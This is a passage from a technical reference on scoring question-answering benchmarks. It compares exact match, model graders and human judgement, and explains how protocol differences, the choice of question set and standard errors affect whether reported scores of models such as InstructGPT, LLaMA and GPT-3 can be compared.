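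The two graders ranked the ten retrieval systems almost perfectly. Each reversed only one pair, whose human scores differed by 0.7 points. Their other errors also came from InstructGPT, but they made the opposite mistake, overrating its long answers relative to its short ones. GPT-4 did slightly better across all 12 systems, with a τ of 0.79.

### What exact match rejected

Across the 12 systems, people accepted 493 distinct answers that exact match had rejected. The researchers sorted them by cause.

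| Cause | Share of the 493 | Example of two acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in other words | 50.3% | See the next three rows |
| – A few words added or left out | 11.4% | "Gospel of Luke" and "in the Gospel of Luke" |
| – Exact answer inside an explanation | 10.1% | "1995" and "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" |
| – Another form of a name | 9.3% | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" |
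| Question with a list of possible answers | 20.6% | Any one of several government monopolies in the United States |
| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" |
| Ambiguous question or wrong reference | 14% | "May 07, 2018" and "February 26, 2018" for the next episode of a series |

Containment would recover all the answers in the explanation row, or about 50 of the 493. It would also recover some from other rows, since "July 4, 1960" contains "1960", so the 10.1% is a minimum. The benefit is probably much larger for a model that answers in sentences. In the study by Wang and colleagues, text-davinci-003 scored 50.7% by containment on a larger set of questions, about four times its zero-shot exact-match score in the 301-question sample.

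The graders accepted more of the 493 answers, though BEM still rejected 217, the prompted grader 149 and GPT-4 137. They accepted most of the answers that differed from the reference in wording, numbers or level of detail. They did little better than exact match when the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong, which makes sense because they receive the same faulty reference.

GPT-4 also made mistakes that exact match can't make. It rejected "Jermaine Jackson" as the singer who performs "Somebody's Watching Me" with Michael Jackson, although that name was on the reference list. In two other cases it replied "No, the candidate is correct", a contradictory answer that a program still has to score as right or wrong.

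List questions remained a common source of wrong rejections for all three graders. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, built a benchmark of 9,045 such questions and found that grading each list as a whole agreed poorly with human judgments. Their program instead pairs each answer item with the most similar reference item, and a model grades each pair. It scores format separately and checks how many reference items appear anywhere in the unprocessed output. A model that recalls the right facts but formats them badly can therefore do well on that check and poorly on format, while exact match on Natural Questions cannot separate the two.

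### The full-benchmark scores that belong to GPT-3

The 2023 paper lists each system's exact-match score on all 3,610 questions alongside the results for the 301. It gives InstructGPT 14.6% zero-shot and 29.9% few-shot, the same scores that Brown and colleagues published for the original GPT-3 in 2020.

The match is almost certainly not a coincidence. The researchers seem to have run InstructGPT only on the sample and copied the older model's scores into the full-benchmark column. The table's caption describes the full-benchmark figures as reported results, and the F1 cells are blank for the two InstructGPT entries but filled for the other ten. The project's file list, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *openqa-eval* page, also labels both InstructGPT output files "NQ301", while the retrieval system's file it lists is labelled just "NQ".

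This doesn't affect the main comparison, because all five rules were applied to InstructGPT's answers to the sample. But quoting a rise from 14.6% to 71.4% compares two different models on two different sets of questions, and the correct starting point is 12.6%.

The sample seems slightly easier than the full benchmark. The ten retrieval systems scored an average of 1.4 points higher on it under exact match.

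### A repeat on questions from 2002

The researchers repeated the test on CuratedTREC 2002, which has 444 questions from the old TREC evaluations. Its reference answers are text patterns, which can allow for several spellings and surrounding words. Seven of the 12 systems took part, including InstructGPT with both prompts, and produced 1,872 distinct answers. The two judges disagreed on 8.0% of these, a lower rate than in the first test, perhaps because the creators of the set had removed ambiguous and outdated questions.

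Patterns came much closer to human judgement than exact match had, scoring the systems 9.9 points too low on average, compared with 24 points for exact match on Natural Questions. Patterns, BEM, the prompted grader and people all ranked the other five systems in the same order.

BEM, the prompted grader and GPT-4 still disagreed with people over InstructGPT. All three scored its zero-shot answers higher, while people scored its few-shot answers higher. This time the difference in human scores was only 1 point, or about four questions. The graders also didn't overrate the zero-shot answers as they had on Natural Questions, so false acceptance of long answers is a weaker explanation here.

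The repeat includes a comparison with LCCmain2002, a statistical system that had scored 88.1% in the original evaluation. Under pattern matching, LCCmain2002 beat every modern system. When humans judged InstructGPT's answers, it led LCCmain2002 by 1.9 points zero-shot and 2.9 points few-shot. The paper also gives the few-shot score as 92%, which doesn't quite agree with a 2.9-point lead. The comparison may favour InstructGPT, because the older system apparently kept its pattern-based score.

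### Newer graders, the same answers

OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003 in January 2024, so outside researchers can no longer collect new answers from it, but they can still regrade the saved ones. Kamalloo and colleagues did this in their 2024 study of open graders, using several newer models to grade the answers. Some of these models were given examples of graded answers in their prompts.

| Grader | Zero-shot answers | Few-shot answers | Difference |
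|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 65.1 | 71.1 | +6.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with grading examples | 67.4 | 72.1 | +4.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with grading examples | 62.8 | 67.1 | +4.3 |
| FLAN-T5 Large with grading examples | 58.5 | 70.8 | +12.3 |
| Zephyr 7B with grading examples | 69.8 | 71.1 | +1.3 |
| Mistral 7B with grading examples | 70.1 | 68.1 | −2.0 |
| People, for comparison | 71.4 | 75.8 | +4.4 |

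Most of these graders scored the few-shot answers higher, as people did, and two came within half a point of the difference that people found. The reversal in 2023 therefore came from particular graders and prompts. A grader can get the difference nearly right and still get the scores wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored both sets of answers more than 8 points too low.

Graders have continued to improve. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's grades with those of two people on 400 short answers. Cohen's kappa was 0.97 and 0.93 between the model and each person, and 0.95 between the two people. Agreement on short answers is little evidence of how well the model would grade long answers with invented details, like those that misled the graders in 2023.

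### Newer models, different tests

No published study seems to have repeated the whole comparison with a newer answering model. That would require zero-shot and few-shot answers to the same questions, scored by string matching, by a grader and by people. The closest studies each cover part of this.

Ho and colleagues tested eight open models from 2023 and 2024 on questions with passages, using only zero-shot prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Exact match again reversed the order of two models. On HotpotQA, Mistral 7B scored 14.8% and the larger Mixtral 8x7B scored 7.1%, but under their best grader the scores were 75.5% and 84.6%. In the sample that people checked, none of Llama 3.1 70B's answers matched a reference exactly, often because the model added a percent sign or a unit such as "years".

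Ho and colleagues also report correlations with human judgement of 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and up to 0.85 for a model grader. The first two figures are close to the 0.23 and 0.37 in the 2023 study, but they are correlations between marks on individual answers, while the 2023 figures compare rankings of whole systems.

Researchers now sometimes use demonstrations only to control the format of answers. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) put two solved questions before each closed-book question so that instruction-tuned models would give brief, comparable answers. It did not measure how much the solved questions changed the scores.

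Demonstrations can also change how often a model declines to answer. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) gave newer models three example responses before questions from the public about government services in the UK. The models gave shorter answers and declined more often, and their average score, which was based on the facts in each response, fell. These responses are much longer than a name or a date, so the result may not carry over to Natural Questions. But it suggests that a repeat of the 2023 test should count abstentions separately, since examples that make a model's answers shorter may also make it abstain more often.

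## When two reported scores can be compared

Two scores can be compared if they were measured with the same protocol, or if the gap between them is too large for differences in protocol to explain. Scores reported under the same benchmark name may not meet either condition.

### Different tests with the same name

Touvron and colleagues tested LLaMA on the development set of TriviaQA's filtered version. They explain that GPT-3 and Google's PaLM had been tested on the test set of the unfiltered version, but that its online evaluation server was no longer available.

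Scores depend heavily on which set is used. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports results on both sets for two DeepMind models, Gopher and the smaller Chinchilla. It describes the filtered set as the one from earlier retrieval research and the unfiltered set as the usual one for large language models.

| Model and question set | No demonstrations | 5 | 64 |
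|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, unfiltered test set | 67.0 | 73.2 | 72.3 |
| Chinchilla, filtered development set | 55.4 | 64.1 | 64.6 |
| Gopher, unfiltered test set | 52.8 | 63.6 | 61.3 |
| Gopher, filtered development set | 43.5 | 57.0 | 57.2 |

The same Chinchilla model scores 11.6 points lower zero-shot on the filtered set than on the unfiltered one. The question set also changes how much demonstrations seem to help. Going from zero to 64 demonstrations adds 5.3 points to Chinchilla's score on the unfiltered set and 9.2 on the filtered one. Going from 5 to 64 lowers both models' scores on the unfiltered set and raises them slightly on the filtered one. The two sets differ in filtering and split, so these results don't show which difference matters more.

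Papers sometimes use different names for the same set of test questions. Hoffmann and colleagues label their Natural Questions results "dev", while Touvron and colleagues say they used the test split. These are probably the same 3,610 questions, because the open version of Natural Questions takes its test questions from the original benchmark's development set.

EvalScope, a current evaluation toolkit, includes Wikipedia text in its TriviaQA prompts, so its version isn't a closed-book test. The 7,993 prompts average about 54,000 characters. For a question about which Lloyd Webber musical opened in the US in December 1993, the prompt includes an article on Andrew Lloyd Webber. The toolkit gives no demonstrations by default, allows containment as the scoring rule and labels the result "acc", for accuracy. A high score on this version may show mainly that a model can find an answer in a long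 document.

Closed-book protocols for TriviaQA vary too. The two November 2026 papers mentioned earlier both asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, among others, for short answers, but they differed in more than the scoring rule:

| | *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* | *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | A sample of 2,000 | A random sample of 500 |
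| Instruction | Use a single word or phrase | Give only the answer, with no explanation |
| Scoring rule | Exact match after normalisation | Any reference answer appears anywhere in the output, ignoring capitals |

Each paper uses its own rule to compare versions of a model, and either rule is sound for that purpose. If a later survey put both sets of scores in one column headed "TriviaQA", readers could mistakenly compare scores produced under different rules.

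Even the name of a scoring rule may need checking. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* lists answers that became correct after the researchers disabled part of a model, including "Mars (Olympus Mons)" for the reference "Mars" and "360 members" for "360". Strict exact match would reject both unless the reference lists contained those strings, which is unlikely. The researchers may have judged these examples by eye, or their scoring program may be more lenient than its name suggests.

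### Rerunning models and copying scores

Scores are safest to compare when the same program tests every model with identical prompts and scoring. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) did this for Metis-1.6, a pair of small language models built by a single researcher. Vollmer compared the base versions with 27 other models and the further-trained versions with 28.

Touvron and colleagues had to copy some scores because several competing models weren't public. Their table gives LLaMA 65B 39.9% and PaLM 540B 39.6% on Natural Questions with 64 demonstrations, and they describe LLaMA's results as state of the art. The lead is 0.3 points, or 11 questions. A program cut LLaMA's answers at the first comma, and PaLM's score came from another team. A small difference in how answers were extracted could easily change a score by more than 11 questions.

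Even one shared program can favour some models over others, as the colon that ended outputs early on the Open LLM Leaderboard did.

When a rerun is impossible, an evaluator can at least test one model that already has a published score. If the evaluator's program reproduces that score to within chance variation, its other results are easier to compare with published ones.

### How far chance can move a score

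A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions its authors could have included. A different sample would give a slightly different score. If p is the share of N questions that a model gets right, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N).

The standard error of a 30% score on the 3,610 questions of Natural Questions is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 3,610), or about 0.8 percentage points. About 95% of the time, a score falls within two standard errors of the share the model would get right on an unlimited number of similar questions. A score of 30% therefore suggests a true share between about 28.5% and 31.5%.

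For two scores on separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is

SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

This formula is also a cautious choice when both models answered the same questions but only their total scores are available. The table applies it to four comparisons from earlier in this reference. The last two come from the 301-question test of InstructGPT.

| Comparison | Scores | Gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
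|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B and 33B, no demonstrations | 23.8 and 24.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| LLaMA 33B and 65B, 64 demonstrations | 36.0 and 39.9 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| InstructGPT zero-shot and few-shot, judged by people | 71.4 and 75.8 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| InstructGPT zero-shot and few-shot, exact match | 12.6 and 33.9 | 21.3 | 3.3 | 6.4 |

A gap of less than about two standard errors between two scores could easily be due to chance. InstructGPT's gain is that small when people judge the answers, but not when they are scored by exact match. LLaMA 33B's lead over the larger 65B model is also that small when neither is given demonstrations.

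Scores from small samples are harder to compare. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* reports changes in factual recall of −5.0 to +2.8 points on 500 TriviaQA questions after layers were copied from one model into another. At an accuracy of 60%, the difference between two scores on separate sets of 500 questions has a standard error of 3.1 points, so the largest gain could well be noise.

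EleutherAI tells users of its harness never to report scores from runs that use only some of the questions. Such a score can be misleading if the chosen questions are unlike the rest. A random sample avoids that bias but still gives a less precise estimate than the full set.

### Why pairing helps

When two models answer the same questions, they tend to get the same easy ones right and the same hard ones wrong. Those questions don't affect the gap between their scores. Only the questions on which one model is right and the other wrong do. Suppose the second model gains g questions that the first got wrong and loses l that the first got right. Then

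difference = (g − l) / N, and SE = √(g + l − (g − l)² / N) / N.

Researchers published these counts for one of the grafting experiments, in which they put layers from a reasoning model into a medical model and tested the result on 1,273 multiple-choice medical questions. The new model gained 101 correct answers and lost 86, so its accuracy rose by 1.2 points. The paired standard error is 1.07 points. It would be 1.75 points if the two scores came from separate sets of questions, so an unpaired test would need about 2.7 times as many questions for the same precision.

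Even with pairing, the gain is only about one standard error. The counts also show changes that the total can hide. A graft at another position made 134 wrong answers right and 134 right answers wrong, so the score stayed the same.

The researchers calculated their margins of error with a paired bootstrap. A program draws questions at random, with repeats, until it has a set as large as the original. It keeps each question's two marks together, recalculates the difference, and repeats the process 10,000 times. The interval covers the middle 95% of these differences. The method also works for marks that aren't simply right or wrong, such as token F1.

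For InstructGPT's answers, human judges accepted 13 more of the 301 with demonstrations than without. The totals alone don't show how many questions were gained and lost, but the paired formula shows how much this matters:

| Gained | Lost | Paired standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 28 | 15 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 65 | 52 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

The last row shows roughly what would happen if success with one prompt were unrelated to success with the other, and its standard error matches the unpaired one. But the same model probably got many of the same questions right with both prompts, so a paired test might well have found a real improvement. Anyone with the saved marks could run that test in a few minutes.

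### What the standard error leaves out

All these formulas treat the prompt, the extraction and the scoring rule as fixed. They measure only the uncertainty from the choice of benchmark questions, so a score with a tiny standard error can still change greatly when someone rewords the prompt.

Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in visual question answering, where a model answers short questions about an image. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, they tested Qwen2.5-VL on the 5,000 questions of TextVQA with several versions of the instructions. The model scored 25.8% (standard error about 0.6 points) when the prompt ended "Provide a brief, exact answer" and 86.8% when it ended "Reply with only the short exact answer".

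The researchers attribute the low score to long-winded answers and treat this model as an outlier. For the other three open models, a change of wording altered the mark on an average of 5.5% of TextVQA questions, which is still enough to matter when two models' scores are one point apart.

The choice of evaluator also changed results. For example, the official scoring rejected "Air France" because the reference was "Airfrance". Ye and colleagues gave the rejected answers to a model grader, which saw the question, the references and the answer but not the image. People checked a sample of 570 of these answers and agreed with 97.6% of the grader's acceptances.

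| Benchmark | Average rise after regrading, four open models | Smallest official gap between neighbouring models |
|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA, text in photographs | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| TextVQA, text in photographs | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| DocVQA, documents | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| ChartQA, machine-written questions | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Regrading mostly preserved the ranking of the four models, though one neighbouring pair changed places on TextVQA and another on DocVQA. On the first three benchmarks, the average correction was several times the smallest gap between models, so a narrow lead there may reflect how a model phrases its answers. The correction was smallest on ChartQA, where 86% of the questions are answered with a number, a date, or yes or no.

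Ye and colleagues regraded only rejected answers, so their corrections could raise a score but never lower it. Any wrong answers that the official rules had accepted still counted as correct.

### A test that separates the causes

To find out what demonstrations do, an evaluator can combine several prompts with several scoring rules. The model answers the same questions with each prompt, and the evaluator saves the outputs and applies every rule to all of them. At least three prompts are useful:

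- the question alone
- the question with an instruction to give only the answer
- the question after five demonstrations

If the exact match score with the second prompt is close to the score with demonstrations, the demonstrations mostly taught the model to be brief. If people also accept many more answers with demonstrations than with the instruction, the demonstrations helped in another way, perhaps by showing the model what kind of answer to give.

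The extraction program should be the same for every prompt, and it has to work on the responses to all of them. For example, a program that keeps only the first line may discard the answer when a conversational model begins with a line of introduction.

Each score should appear with the mean answer length and the share of abstentions. For example, *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* reports that disabling parts of the Llama model raised its exact-match score on TriviaQA, while its mean answer length barely changed, from 4.32 to 4.35. Shorter answers therefore couldn't explain the improvement.

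The evaluator should also run the few-shot condition with several random sets of demonstrations and try several wordings of each instruction. The range of scores shows how much the result depends on these choices, which usually go unnoticed.

People should then read the answers on which the rules disagree, ideally without knowing which prompt produced them. A small sample of the other answers is also necessary, because two rules can make the same mistake. Suppose exact match and a model grader give these verdicts on 1,000 answers, and people read 50 from each group:

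| Verdicts | Answers | Right, of the 50 checked |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 400 | 50 |
| They disagree | 150 | 35 |
| Both reject | 450 | 3 |

Weighting each group by its size gives an estimate of the share that is really correct:

0.40 × 1.00 + 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.06 = 0.532, or 53.2%.

The last 2.7 points come from right answers that both rules rejected, so an evaluator who read only the disagreements would have missed them. With this estimate for each prompt, the evaluator can split a gain under exact match into a change in correctness and a change in form, as in the InstructGPT example.

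### What to report

A reader can judge a score, and another researcher can reproduce it, if the paper includes the following details. The entries are made up.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Questions | Natural Questions, open version, all 3,610 test questions, original reference answers |
| Documents or search | None |
| Model | Exact version, and the date of the test |
| Prompt | Full text, five demonstrations drawn at random from the training set, no chat template |
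| Generation | Greedy decoding, at most 64 tokens, no stop strings |
| Extraction | Everything before the first line break |
| Scoring rule | Exact match after SQuAD normalisation |
| Model grader, if any | Exact version and full grading prompt |
| Abstentions | 4% of answers, marked wrong |
| Answer length | 2.3 words on average |
| Result | 31.2%, standard error 0.8; range over five sets of demonstrations, 30.4% to 31.9% |
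| Files | Every output, extracted answer and mark |

Reports need to state the number of demonstrations, even when it is zero. They also need to state whether the model wrote its answers or chose from a list of options, which EleutherAI tells users to check first when a score looks wrong. The information in the last row lets other researchers run a paired comparison or apply a new scoring rule without running the model again.

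Ye and colleagues propose a template for visual question answering that adds a breakdown by answer type. It also lists empty outputs, partial answers and formatting failures separately from answers that are wrong in meaning. Both additions would suit text-only benchmarks, where dates and lists cause more scoring errors than single names.

These details take little space to report. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* gives the question sample, its random seed, the instruction, the decoding method, the output limit and the scoring rule for TriviaQA in one short paragraph.

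### Two numbers from different papers

Few published scores come with all these details, but a reader can still work through the main possibilities in order.

1. Check that both papers used the same questions and gave the model the same kind of input. If the question sets differ, look for a third model with scores on both.
2. Compare the prompts, including any change to a benchmark's own instructions. Epoch AI's scores on SimpleQA Verified from before and after its August 2026 instruction to guess, for example, don't belong in one ranking.
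3. Compare the extraction and scoring rules, and work out which model each difference favours. If a model scores higher under exact match than its rival does under containment, the difference in rules can't explain its lead.
4. Calculate the standard error of the gap. If the gap is less than about two standard errors, treat the models as tied unless a paired test is available.
5. Ask whether protocol differences of this kind have produced gaps as large elsewhere. GPT-3's two zero-shot scores on WebQuestions were 14.6 points apart, so a gap of 10 points between a strict protocol and a lenient one is weak evidence about the models.

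The LLaMA and GPT-3 papers report TriviaQA scores of 64.0% for LLaMA 13B and 71.2% for GPT-3, both with 64 demonstrations. LLaMA's score is from the filtered development set and GPT-3's is from the unfiltered test set, so the 7.2-point gap isn't a reliable measure of the difference between the models.

Chinchilla and Gopher have scores on both sets. With 64 demonstrations, Chinchilla scored 7.7 points lower on the filtered set and Gopher 4.1 points lower. If GPT-3's score fell by as much as Chinchilla's, it would be 63.5% on the filtered set, just below LLaMA 13B's. If it fell by as much as Gopher's, it would be 67.1%, three points above LLaMA 13B's. The published scores therefore don't show whether GPT-3 or LLaMA 13B would do better on the same questions.
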